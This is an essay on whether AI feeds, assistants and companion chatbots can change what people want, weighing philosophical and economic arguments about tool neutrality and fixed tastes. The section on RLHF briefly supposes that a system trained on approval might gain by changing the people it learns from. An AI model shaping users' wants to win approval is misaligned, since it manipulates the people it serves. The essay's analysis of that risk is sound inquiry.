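# Can AI Systems Change What People Want? The Case for Stable Human Values and the Evidence Against It

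## What it would mean for a tool to change what a person wants

Whether artificial intelligence can change what people want, as well as help them get it, is a question in the philosophy of technology, economics, psychology and AI safety research. It concerns systems that choose what people see or that talk with them: social media feeds, assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companion chatbots. On the stability view, these systems are like earlier tools in that they change people's means, information and habits, but not their basic preferences, values or identity. On the shaping view, AI systems can change people's basic preferences, values and identity too, and sometimes do.

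Many people now use AI systems for more than looking things up. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national survey, found that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) in the past week. Among users, 34% said a model had played a role in a career change.

### From a choice to an identity

Take a chemistry teacher, Ruth, who tells an AI assistant in September that she means to apply for head of department when the post falls vacant. Over the winter she talks the plan through with it most weeks. In March the post comes up and she does not apply. Any of these might have changed:

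1. A single choice. The form was long, she had thirty reports to write that weekend, and the assistant's last answer happened to end on the drawbacks. A week later she would have applied.
2. A belief. She now thinks the post would eat up most of her teaching hours, because she read as much in one of the assistant's answers.
3. An instrumental preference, which is a want that depends on beliefs about what leads to what. She wanted the post for the salary, and has learned that exam marking would bring in the same. She has stopped wanting the post. She wants the money exactly as before.
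4. A basic preference, which is a want held for its own sake. She used to like the thought of running something, whatever it paid. The liking has gone, and no new fact about the post explains why.
5. A value, meaning a general and lasting standard by which a person judges particular options. She used to think that people who are good at organising owe it to others to do it. She has dropped that standard, and it shows outside work as well: she has left the choir committee.
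6. Identity, in the sense of the traits and commitments without which a person would no longer seem to be who they are. Her sister finds her a different woman. (She is the same human being, of course. The old puzzle about what it takes for someone to survive over time is a separate matter.)

The school sees the same thing in all six cases, which is that no application arrives.

Economists and computer scientists often work backwards from choices to wants, and call the result revealed preferences. One standard formula for doing this goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set it out as the most common model of choice in machine learning:

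$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, and U is how much an outcome is worth to her. 𝔼 averages this worth over what she believes might happen. β measures how reliably she picks the better option, and when it is zero she chooses at random.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Let β be 1, and let staying in her present job be worth 1 to Ruth. Being head of department is worth 3 if it leaves her time to teach and −1 if it does not. In September she puts the chance of the good version at three in four. The post then has an expected worth of 2, and the formula makes it 73% likely that she applies. By March she has come to think the chance is only one in four. The expected worth falls to 0 and the probability to 27%. Now run it again with her September beliefs intact, and let the good version lose its charm,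 so that it is worth a third of a point instead of 3. The expected worth is again 0 and the probability again 27%. In the first run a belief changed and in the second a want did, and nobody could tell them apart from what she did. Asking whether she still wants the post would not help much either, since she would say no in both. (Tiredness is different again. It lowers β, which pulls the odds towards 50% and touches neither her beliefs nor her wants.)

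More data on Ruth's choices would not necessarily solve this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that even favouring the simplest explanation fails to single out a plausible account of what a person wants. One account that fits the behaviour equally well is that the person is trying to frustrate her own preferences.

The six levels also overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a preference as just a ranking of two options, which might reflect a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement. People construct these rankings from things such as their ideas of honesty, beauty or health. In the researchers' model, a person evaluates the options by each standard separately, weighs the results against one another where she can, and then decides. Ruth may therefore hold all the values she held in September but weigh them differently, because months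 of conversation often brought up her free time and seldom her duty to colleagues. If the new weighting fades in a week, only her choice has changed, but if it lasts and shapes her other decisions, it seems fair to count it as a change in her values, though she has neither gained nor lost one.

Ruth might have lost interest in the idea anyway. To attribute the change to the assistant, we have to compare what she wants in March with what she would have wanted in March without those conversations. That difference is the induced preference shift. Nobody can observe it directly in a single person, because the same person can't both have the conversations and not have them.

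### Three kinds of system

A recommender feed selects and orders items such as videos, posts or products. Its operators train a model to predict how a user will react to each item (whether she will click, keep watching, share it or come back tomorrow) and put the items with the best predicted reactions at the top. Her actual reactions then become training data. This process is called engagement optimisation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much of the research on such systems assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. That is a large assumption, because people can pay attention to things they don't find rewarding, as when drivers slow down to look at a car crash.

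General assistants answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. The reward model usually relies on the Boltzmann formula with two options, so it predicts a person's choice more confidently when the gap between the two scores is wider. RLHF therefore uses a rater's approval as a proxy for what is good for the user, much as a feed uses clicks, and a system might gain by changing the people whose reactions it learns from.

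Companion chatbots are meant to keep people company. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines AI companionship as a bonded relationship like those people have with family, friends and romantic partners. These chatbots typically run on the same sort of language model as assistants, with a personality and some memory of past conversations added. Their makers can tune them on ratings, as with assistants, or on how long conversations last and how often users return, as with feeds.

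In practice the last two kinds overlap. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to a language model for some social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. That includes people who only wanted amusement, but 31% of the whole group considered their chatbot a friend. Most of them were talking to a general assistant. In that period, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around invented characters. So a person can have a companion without having looked for one, and Ruth's weekly talks about her career might well count as companionship.

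### Strong and weak forms of the two views

The strong form of the stability view is that people's basic preferences, values and identity never change, so assistants do not change them. Almost nobody believes this, since people convert, emigrate, have children and lose faith in political parties. The weak form accepts that these things change but denies that assistants are among the causes. On this view, an assistant may give Ruth information, save her hours and leave her worse at writing her own letters, but she will care about the same things after using it as she did before. Many people hold something like this view, often without spelling it out, when they call an assistant just a tool.

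The strong form of the shaping view is that AI systems remake what nearly all heavy users want, because powerful tools always do this. The weak form is that some AI systems sometimes change some people's basic preferences, values or identity.

The two strong forms cannot both be true, but both could easily be false, so an argument against one does little to support the other. The live dispute is between the weak forms. Taken literally, they cannot both be true either, because one well-documented case of an assistant changing someone's values would refute the claim that assistants never do so. A sensible defender of stability probably means something looser, such as that assistants change people's wants no more than a library book or a talkative colleague would. The dispute is then about how often assistants change people's wants, whose wants they change and by how much, and single cases cannot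 settle it.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the levels are separated. Someone who holds the weak stability view can accept that AI erodes skills, spreads false beliefs or changes how people spend their evenings. A forecast about the systems of 2035 also doesn't conflict with a claim about today's assistants.

### What experts and the public expect

Over the winter of 2024–25, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts how AI might affect "core human traits and behaviors" by 2035. Nearly 200 wrote essays in reply, including defenders of both views.

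Alexa Raad (2025), a technology executive, comes closest to the weak stability view. She argues that smartphones changed behaviour "without fundamentally altering human essence", and she expects creativity, empathy, critical thinking and the capacity for deep relationships to persist alongside AI, though people may express them differently. Yet she also thinks that as AI systems curate more of life, staying authentically oneself will take conscious effort. This is a significant concession, because if people must make an effort to stay themselves, AI can presumably affect who they are.

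Paul Saffo (2025), a Silicon Valley forecaster, takes the strong shaping view that tools transform the people who use them, and that more powerful tools transform them more profoundly. The engineer Nell Watson (2025) describes a mechanism for such change. She expects AI to supply what she calls supernormal stimuli, artificial experiences that trigger human responses more intensely than natural ones do, and she worries most that simulated success will dampen the drive to achieve anything difficult. This is a claim about basic preferences, because people would still know how to strive but would care less about doing it. She does not think this outcome is inevitable.

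Other contributors expect some parts of a person to stay stable while others change. Chris Arkenberg (2025), a research manager at Deloitte, expects the basic needs (survival, shelter, reproduction, competition, belonging) to persist as they did through earlier technological revolutions, while how people pursue them changes. He expects the most change in what he calls the softer traits, and he sees identity and social habits already shifting to make room for companions that are not human. He also counts identity among the needs that persist. The two claims are largely compatible, because the need for an identity can remain while its content changes. The consultant Rabia Yasmeen, whose scenario appears in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I*, imagines assistants that help to create their users' life goals and, by taking over chores, free them for "what truly matters to them".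 Helping to create goals would shape what users want, while freeing them for what truly matters implies that some of what they want stays the same. Yasmeen doesn't explain in the scenario how users would know which of the goals had mattered to them beforehand.

The centre also asked the experts multiple-choice questions, and later asked 1,005 American adults the same questions. Of the experts, 301 answered at least part of the canvassing. The experts' forecasts in the table come from Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* and the trait-by-trait results of the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025). The public's answers, from July 2025, come from the centre's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025).

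| Expected by 2035 | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change deep or revolutionary | 61% | 52% |
| Overall change moderate | 31% | 38% |
| Overall change minor or none | 8% | 10% |
| Little or no change in "the essence of being human" | 6% | 5% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose: more negative change than positive | 39% | 42% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose: little or no change | 14% | 10% |
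| Trust in widely shared values and norms: more negative change than positive | 48% | 41% |
| Trust in widely shared values and norms: little or no change | 11% | 10% |

The 6% figure, which makes the stability view look almost unsupported, is a poor count of the people who hold the weak version of that view. The centre defined the essence of being human broadly, to include people's conduct and way of life as well as their values and their view of themselves and the world, so someone who expects new habits but unchanged values would have to answer that there will be change. Even Raad's essay, the closest to the stability view among these essays, predicts a "profound shift" in how people think and connect. The item on identity, meaning and purpose is a closer measure, at 14%, though it also combines several things. The item on shared values concerns people's trust in those values, which can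 collapse while everyone's own values stay the same. The wording matters a good deal for both groups, and the experts were not a random sample, so their percentages describe only the people who replied.

Rainie and Anderson's 2026 survey also had no option for people who think their sense of purpose will stay much as it is. Given two opposing statements, 64% of adults agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it will free people to find greater purpose.

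People gave more positive answers about their own experience than about the future of humanity in the same researchers' survey. Of the language model users, 52% said that AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% said it had worsened it. Motivation is about the closest the survey came to measuring what people want. However, 22% said they had felt manipulated. Neither figure is much evidence in this dispute, because a person may feel manipulated over a purchase without any change in her values, and a person whose wants have changed gradually over two years may simply feel motivated.

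A March 2026 poll covered something closer to Ruth's case. In Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026), 22% of 1,000 American adults agreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI's help would still feel like their own, 45% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The question was hypothetical, and it was about whether a purpose would feel like one's own, not whether it would be new. Ruth's purpose could change over the winter and still feel entirely hers.

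## The argument that tools serve human ends and do not set them

People who doubt that an assistant could have changed what Ruth wants often argue that the assistant is a tool. Philosophers call the view behind this argument instrumentalism. Evan Selinger (2012) described and then criticised it in *The Philosophy of the Technology of the Gun*, an essay for the *Atlantic* after a mass shooting in Colorado. On his account, instrumentalists hold that a technology is neutral in itself, whether people use it for good or bad purposes, and that it serves people's beliefs and desires without significantly constraining them, let alone determining them. His example was the slogan "Guns don't kill people. People kill people." A few days later, in *Writing Tools and the Instrumentalist Conception of Technology*, he found the same idea in the phrase "the Web is just a tool".

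One reason to accept this view is that people can use the same tool for opposite ends. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes Noam Chomsky's reported remark that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry's observation that GPS, invented to launch nuclear missiles, now helps to deliver pizzas. Since the hammer is the same in both cases, the ends must come from somewhere else, most obviously the person holding it. The view also fits how we assign blame. We hold the shooter responsible, not the gun, which cannot coerce or possess anyone.

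In *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), the philosopher Joseph Pitt traces whatever is good or bad about an artifact to people's decisions. People choose its material and shape, and which tool to use for a job, based on their values. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand the moral side of a technology should study the people who made and used it. He sees no reason to attribute agency to a tree just because he has to walk around it.

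### Pitt's argument and its critics

In 2014 Pitt gave a full defence of the value-neutrality thesis, the claim that artifacts carry no values of their own and that only their uses can be good or bad. Heyndels reconstructs it like this:

1. If an artifact embodies moral values, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. Nobody can identify moral values empirically from an artifact.
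3. Therefore artifacts do not embody moral values, and necessarily so.

The word "necessarily" makes the thesis easy to refute in principle, because one possible artifact with a value in it would be a counterexample. A critic can therefore grant that some artifacts, such as spoons, are neutral.

Pitt supports the second premise by asking readers to look at an actual road or bridge. He sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He also points out that one object means different things to different people. Virginia Tech's football stadium is a symbol of prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player, so Pitt asks whose values it would contain.

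Boaz Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, rejects both premises. Against the first, he argues that a value can be present without being recognisable. A blind woman may value excellence in archery, for example, but be unable to recognise an excellent archer. He adds that values in technology are often effective because people overlook them. The bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by hardly notice them. Heyndels thinks that neither example refutes the premise. The blind woman could judge an archer by how she talks about the sport or how steadily she draws the bow, and the value in the bench is still detectable, even if it is hard to detect. Miller would need an example of a value that nobody could detect, and he doesn't give one.

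Miller replies to the second premise that people do identify values in artifacts. The designers of a computer game for teaching girls to program wrote gender equity into their design documents as a guiding value. A danger sign embodies safety in its shape and reflective surface as well as its wording. He proposes a general test: an artifact embodies a value if some value-laden function needs certain physical features to work well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. The bars on the bench seem to pass this test. Heyndels answers that Pitt could accept all these examples. A message needs paint and metal, but they don't make it a message. It is one only because people read it that way. Pitt has a reply as long as we think of the sign as only a physical object.

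Heyndels's own objection is that an artifact is more than a physical object. A hammer can be bad and a car can malfunction, but these terms don't apply to a lump of steel described only in physical terms. To describe an artifact properly, we have to mention its function and usually the intentions of the people who made it or use it. Researchers often discover functions. Biologists worked out what hearts are for, historians search archives for what a planner intended, and anthropologists can find that a totem pole holds a group together although nobody in the group meant it to. Once we know that a sea dike is meant to protect people from floods, or that the spikes on a bench are meant to keep homeless people off it, we have identified a value by ordinary empirical means. A device can also go against a value without anyone intending it, as when an HP camera in a 2009 video followed a white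 woman's face but not a black man's.

I think this is the right place to attack the argument, but the objection does less damage to Pitt's position than it might seem to. A historian who finds the reason for the spikes has learned what the council wanted, and Pitt never denied that councils have values. Heyndels himself traces the values in artifacts back to human intentions or culpable inattention. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to locate the value in the bench or in the council. Miller argues for the bench because it lasts. According to a famous story, which some historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses had bridges on Long Island built too low for buses to keep black passengers away from the beaches. If the story is true, the bridges went on keeping them away long after most people had turned against such policies.

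### What neutrality leaves open

Even if Pitt is right about all of this, it doesn't follow that the assistant left Ruth's values unchanged. A bottle of whisky contains no values either, but a man who drinks one every day for ten years may stop caring about his work and his children. The value-neutrality thesis is about what an artifact contains, so it doesn't support the stability view, which is about what happens to the person who uses it.

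Conversely, an artifact might embody values without changing anyone's. A spiked bench stops a man from lying down, but it does not make him share the council's opinion of him.

Both camps tend to overlook the difference between whether technology is neutral and whether it changes what people want. The instrumentalists Selinger describes assert both that technology is neutral and that it leaves people's desires alone. Northeastern University's material on value-conscious design asserts that technologies change what and whom people care about, but its example is a fitness app that excludes anyone who doesn't read English or can't afford an expensive phone. The example shows whom the designers had in mind, but it gives no reason to think that the app's users came to care about different things.

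Pitt himself, a leading defender of the view that artifacts are neutral, accepts that what people do can change what they value. In *Ethical Colonialism* he advises people to consider how their actions affect their own values and goals. He asks what lying does to a person's self-image and what shooting deer implies about her idea of a civilised human being. Much of what people do involves tools, so using tools may also change what they value.

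The stability view holds that because tools are neutral, using them does not change what people want. This inference also depends on the premise that the wants guiding a person's use of a tool come from outside that use and are not altered by it.

A hammer comes close to meeting this condition. It is the same for every user, and its owner usually knows beforehand what she wants to build. Even here the premise isn't strictly true. Someone who takes up carpentry to save money may find after five years that she loves making joints for its own sake. That is a new basic preference, and she could hardly have acquired it without tools. But the change is slow, and it would have been much the same with another hammer.

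A conversational system meets the condition much less well than a hammer does. Ruth often used the assistant to think about her ends, and over the winter she more or less asked it whether the post was worth wanting. It answered in sentences, which is how people ordinarily change one another's minds about what matters. Its answers also depended on what she had just typed, and its developers had adjusted the model towards whatever people approve of.

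A defender of stability could instead make the looser claim that assistants change people no more than library books do. But books have sometimes changed people's values drastically, and the comparison is imperfect because a book has the same text for every reader. Calling assistants tools can't settle how much they change people, so the answer has to come from evidence about assistants.

Some philosophers think the trouble for neutrality starts later than this. John Danaher (2017), writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, expected the thesis to lose its appeal once machines have preferences of their own and act on them, which he thought had not quite happened yet. But the extra premise can fail well before that point, because something without preferences, such as whisky, can still change what people want.

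### A train, a harvester, a gun and a pill

Several critics hold that tools do more than serve the ends people bring to them. They disagree considerably about what else tools do, and not all of them think tools affect people's values.

David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, rejects a moral version of neutrality, on which an invention can do harm on balance only if its users have blameworthy preferences or don't know what they are doing. He argues that inventions change how much time, effort and money people's options take. His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local production is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1 (the numbers are invented). Broadway then comes to 10 − 6 = 4, so she sees the local show. When a new high-speed train cuts the journey to an hour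 each way, Broadway comes to 10 − 2 = 8, and she goes there instead.

Nothing bad happens to Iris, but the same reasoning can ruin a fishery. Industrial equipment makes large catches cheap. Each boat gains by taking more than its share, and once the others do so, a captain who holds back loses income without saving the fish. Television affects individuals in a similar way. It is rewarding tonight, while the rewards of learning an instrument come over years, and most people give too little weight to the distant future. Morrow regards these preferences as ordinary failings at worst. Danaher is less forgiving, since a captain who understands the problem and overfishes anyway seems to deserve some blame. He adds that technology can also push people towards good outcomes, for instance by making it easier to check that everyone keeps to an agreement.

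Morrow's argument is a problem for anyone who assumes that value-neutrality and the stability view go together, because he rejects value-neutrality while holding preferences constant. He says explicitly that the train isn't subtly altering Iris's psychology. (Economists have a general theory of this kind, in which tastes stay fixed while prices change.) However, Morrow assumes fixed preferences rather than deriving them from his model. After two years of Broadway, Iris might care far more about theatre than she used to, or be unable to sit through an amateur production, and the model as he presents it doesn't account for either change.

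The political theorist Langdon Winner argues in *Technologies as Forms of Life* (1983) that technologies change whole ways of living by restructuring people's physical and social worlds. He says people sleepwalk through this process because they think of a tool as something they can pick up and put down again. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, he writes that devices "shed their tool-like qualities to become part of our very humanity" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

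Morrow explains the effects of the mechanical tomato harvester, one of the machines Winner discusses. Only growers with a lot of land found it worth buying. It let them sell tomatoes for less, so the price fell. Small growers, still picking by hand, had to pick more tomatoes to earn the same amount, and tomato farming became concentrated among far fewer growers. None of this required anyone's values to change. But a girl born in the area ten years later would have no neighbours working small farms, and it would probably never occur to her to want one. A population's wants can therefore change even though each individual's wants stay the same. A defender of the stability view could accept all of this, because the view concerns people who use a tool, and the girl has never used a harvester.

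In his mediation theory, Peter-Paul Verbeek builds on the philosopher Don Ihde to argue that a technology stands between a person and the world and shapes both. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek argues that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim, so that when someone is shot, the agency lies in the person and the gun together. Selinger, following Ihde, describes how holding a gun changes what a person perceives, so that fewer things look dangerous and more things seem to call for a violent response.

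Miller is sympathetic to the theory but doubts that it will persuade people whose experience is different. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, found the power intoxicating and knew that he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Their accounts suggest that the effect depends heavily on who carries the gun and where. Canada's account alone would support the weak shaping view for guns, but only if his wants had changed. He may have acquired a taste for power, or he may have wanted the same things as before, such as safety and respect, and become more willing to shoot for them. Selinger compares the effect of a gun to the way people feel cleverer when they walk around Harvard, but that feeling presumably wears off soon after they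 leave, and a change of values would have to last longer.

His follow-up essay has an example closer to AI assistants. The media theorist Friedrich Kittler claimed that a typewriter changed Nietzsche's writing from arguments to aphorisms. But Nietzsche bought the machine because his sight was failing and reading and writing became painful after twenty minutes. These problems might have shortened his sentences even without a typewriter. To know the typewriter's effect, we would need to know how he would have written with a pen and the same eye problems.

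The contraceptive pill is the usual example of a technology that changes moral norms. In *Pragmatist Ethics for a Technological Culture*, Keulartz, Korthals and colleagues (2002) use it to argue that artifacts have norms built into them. They describe an artifact as carrying a script that assigns roles and responsibilities. The pill gave women control over whether and when to have children, helped separate sex from reproduction, and changed the balance of power between men and women and how people thought about planning a family.

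Miller gives a humbler example of a new possibility turning into a norm. Judges used to decide sprint races by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras became available, using one became a requirement. Contraception may have a similar effect. Once a couple can easily prevent a pregnancy, other people may hold them responsible for one that an earlier generation would have put down to luck. This comes closer to a change in values than anything that happens to Iris, because it alters a standard by which people judge one another, although the people judged by that standard may not yet hold it themselves.

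### The reply that people still did the choosing

Pitt replies that those who make the argument about the pill have forgotten the pill's history. By his account, a Catholic researcher developed it to regularise the cycles of women who were struggling to conceive, so that they could have more children. If the pill had norms built into it, they would be those of a male-dominated tradition, not the ones Keulartz and colleagues had in mind. Women changed what the pill stood for by what they decided to do with it. Pitt says that to understand its moral significance, we should ask a woman why she chose it. An instrumentalist can say much the same about the other cases, since Iris bought her own ticket and the large growers bought their own harvesters.

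The argument is hard to dismiss as a point about responsibility, though Miller thinks it goes too far. He points out that bus passengers who can't reach a beach because a bridge is too low have not chosen to stay away. He also notes that arms dealers escape blame by calling their products neutral. Heyndels agrees with Pitt that responsibility belongs to people, and includes designers among those responsible.

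However, the question of who is responsible for a choice is separate from the question of where the want behind it came from. Suppose we take Pitt's advice, and a woman tells us that she is on the pill because she wants to qualify as a lawyer before she has children. Her answer is true and the choice is hers, but her grandmother may never have made such a plan at her age, partly because she had no reliable way to carry it out. Miller, drawing on work by Kiran and Verbeek, argues that people define a good life partly by their plans for the future, and that technology affects which plans they can make. For example, nobody could plan to become a commercial pilot before there were aircraft.

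An instrumentalist might say that the two women wanted the same things all along, perhaps security, respect and a life of their own, and that the pill gave the younger one a better means of getting them. That could well be right, but it is hard to test, because almost any new aim can be described as a new means to an older, vaguer one. Describing the old want more vaguely makes the stability view harder to refute but less useful for predicting what people will care about.

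## The argument that tastes stay fixed while prices, skills and information change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (roughly, "there is no arguing about tastes"), the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) built a theory that describes new aims as new means to older wants. They proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. In their view, when people start to behave differently, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes instead of ending the search by saying that tastes have changed.

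The theory depends on a wide sense of "price", which covers time, skill and knowledge as well as money.

### Music, heroin and a fixed utility function

In the older theory of the consumer, people get utility from the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's version, they get it from what the two economists call commodities, such as music appreciation or social prestige. No shop sells these. People produce them at home out of purchased goods, their own time and their own skills:

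$$U = U(Z_1, Z_2, \ldots), \qquad Z_i = f_i(\text{goods}, \text{time}, \text{skill})$$

The Zs are the commodities, and each f describes how a person makes one of them. The function U represents a person's tastes, and it never changes. A commodity has no market price, but it does have a shadow price, which is the money and time a person needs to make one more unit. The shadow price can change while every price in the shops stays the same.

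Stigler and Becker's first example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, and treated this as a change in the man. Stigler and Becker argue that the listener has become more skilled, because each hour of listening adds to a stock of "music capital" that makes later hours more productive.

Suppose Ana has ten free hours a week (the numbers are invented). The music appreciation she gets, M, is her skill multiplied by her hours of listening. Her utility is 2√M + Z, where Z is the number of hours left for everything else. As a beginner she has a skill of 1, and her best choice is one hour of listening, which gives her a utility of 2 + 9 = 11. Two hours would give about 10.8. A few years later her skill is 3, and her best choice is three hours, which gives her nine units of appreciation and a utility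 of 6 + 7 = 13. Her friends say she has fallen in love with string quartets, but her utility formula hasn't changed. She listens three times as much because a unit of appreciation now takes her twenty minutes instead of an hour.

The full model also counts the future benefit of practice:

$$\pi = \frac{w}{MP} - A$$

Here π is the shadow price of appreciation, w is the value of an hour, and MP is how much appreciation one more hour produces. A is the value of the time that today's listening will save the listener later. Because of A, a young listener has a reason to put in more hours than she enjoys at the time. An old listener has less reason to do so because she has fewer years left to benefit.

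Heroin works the other way round, because each use reduces the user's stock of "euphoric capital" and makes the next unit of euphoria more expensive to produce. Whether he then takes more or less heroin depends on how elastic his demand is, meaning how strongly he cuts back on euphoria when its price rises. Suppose his utility is Z − 4/M, where Z is his consumption of other goods and M is euphoria, which equals euphoric capital multiplied by doses. Each dose costs one unit of Z. With capital of 4, his best choice is one dose, which gives four units of euphoria. Once his capital has fallen to 1, his best choice is two doses, which give only two units. His utility function, which represents his tastes, is the same in both cases.

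Stigler and Becker say that addicts' use grows because their demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with. This reverses the usual explanation, that addicts are insensitive to price because they are addicted. They conclude that a tax on a harmfully addictive good mostly takes money from addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one mainly reduces consumption.

### Advertising without persuasion

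Advertising seems harder to explain if tastes are fixed. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote of modern advertising and salesmanship that "their central function is to create desires". Stigler and Becker reply that it is neither necessary nor useful to think so. In their model, advertising supplies knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about how much of a commodity, such as prestige, a product will deliver. If a £100 necklace seems to provide one unit of prestige, prestige costs £100 a unit. If an advertisement convinces a buyer that the necklace provides two units, the price of prestige falls to £50 a unit, and she may buy the necklace even though her taste for prestige hasn't changed.

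Stigler and Becker insist that this is more than a change of vocabulary. In conventional theory, firms in perfectly competitive markets have no reason to advertise, because buyers already know everything about the products. In Stigler and Becker's model, such firms do have a reason, and it may even grow stronger with competition.

But "real or fancied" means that the buyer's tastes stay fixed even if the advertisement is a lie. In this theory, a seller can deceive a customer into almost any purchase without changing her tastes, so it will give little comfort to someone who cares about the stability view because it seems to protect people from manipulation.

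Becker later explained advertising differently. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes his work with Kevin Murphy, which treats an advertisement as a good that people consume alongside the product, as they eat popcorn with a film. Many advertisements raise demand for the product even though they make viewers feel worse, for example by stirring up envy, or guilt towards their children. Becker and Murphy compare this to the way a divorce can increase a person's drinking. On these two accounts, an advertisement can sell a necklace without changing anybody's tastes, either by changing what the buyer believes or simply by making her feel inadequate.

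### What the model explains about an assistant

Suppose Ruth, the chemistry teacher, has the same utility function as Ana, with classroom demonstrations in place of music, and an AI assistant cuts the time she needs to prepare each demonstration from an hour to half an hour. Her best choice rises from one demonstration a week to four. She now spends two hours a week on them instead of one, which leaves an hour less for the choir. The model explains both changes by the shorter preparation time, with no change in her tastes, though a colleague might well conclude that she has come to care more about demonstrations and less about singing.

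It can also explain why she did not apply to be head of department. Perhaps she wants the respect of people whose judgement she trusts. In September, promotion looked like the easiest way to get it. By March, the assistant had improved her lessons so much that she could get the same respect by teaching. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for Iris taking the train to Broadway, but with a fuller account of what the person gets from her choice.

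When circumstances change permanently, young people usually change their behaviour more than old people do. In their discussion of custom, Stigler and Becker suggest that this is because old people have spent decades acquiring skills suited to the earlier circumstances and have fewer years in which to benefit from new ones, not because the young are more impressionable, as observers tend to infer. So if teenagers take to AI systems faster than their grandparents, that alone is not evidence that their tastes are easier to change.

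The weak stability view can therefore plausibly explain a lot of changed behaviour, and it suggests a test. If Ruth loses the assistant, a demonstration will again take an hour to prepare, and she should go back to preparing one a week. If she keeps preparing four, late into the evening, that looks like a new want, but a follower of Stigler and Becker can answer that she has learned to enjoy demonstrations more efficiently. If she gives them up altogether, the answer is that she has forgotten how to prepare them by hand, so each one would now take her more than an hour. Both answers might be true, and somebody could check by timing her, unless the skill in question is one that nobody can time, such as a capacity to get satisfaction from demonstrations.

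### Could any behaviour refute it?

Stigler and Becker say that their thesis of fixed tastes "does not permit of direct proof", and that the choice between it and the opposing view should depend on which gives more useful results. They call their hypothesis trivial in one sense, since it merely tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. This is often good advice, because a researcher who has to look for an explanation based on prices before concluding that tastes have changed will sometimes find one.

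Citing the advice as a finding is a mistake, though. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of the economic literature, argues that whether preferences are stable is strictly a matter of definition. Whenever behaviour changes, economists can look for something else that changed at the same time and write it into the utility function. If they find nothing, they can assume that something unobservable changed, such as human capital. Jacobs quotes Tyler Cowen's complaint that a change in music's ability to produce relaxation is not radically different from a change in the taste for music, and Joel Sobel's point that the modeller can choose the commodities, the recipes and the levels of human capital. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically impossible to refute.

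*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, by Selden and Wei, gives conditions under which, in a setting with a single commodity, a person whose tastes change makes the same consumption plan as someone whose tastes never change. Where these conditions hold, no one could tell whether a person's tastes had changed, even from a complete record of her purchases.

Particular versions of the theory can still fail. Economists can test the claim about taxes, for example, by separately estimating how demand for a commodity responds to price and then checking whether use grows as the model predicts. Critics have also objected that addicts in the model maximise their utility and so should be content, whereas some real addicts check themselves into clinics. Becker answered that a person can make a reasonable bet on not becoming badly addicted and lose it. That is a fair reply, but it shows how many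 outcomes the theory can accommodate. Evidence can count against a given model of smoking without counting against the thesis that some model with fixed tastes is correct.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares models that differ in what they hold fixed. In the first, only a person's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can change as well, and in the third, so can her fundamental desires. The first two models can describe Ruth coming to doubt that the post would leave her time to teach, but only the third can also describe her ceasing to like the idea of running things.

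Stigler and Becker would object that this freedom lets a theorist explain anything by a change of desire. Bradley replies that the changes in belief needed to keep tastes fixed "may well be as ad hoc" as the changes in taste they replace. His third model also constrains such explanations, because a change in one desire has to carry through consistently to the person's other preferences. If Ruth no longer likes running things, other posts that involve running things should also lose their appeal. If only the headship has lost its appeal, a changed belief about the headship is the more likely explanation.

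*Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, adds a case against treating every effect of information as a change in belief. A sociable man learns from a letter that someone he loves has died, and he loses his taste for company. The news changed what he likes. He didn't work out from it that parties had become a worse means to something else he wanted. An assistant that only ever gave Ruth true information could therefore still have changed one of her basic preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli also point out that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside. Since there is a known way for the drug to change what someone wants, it seems strained to insist that only a price has changed.

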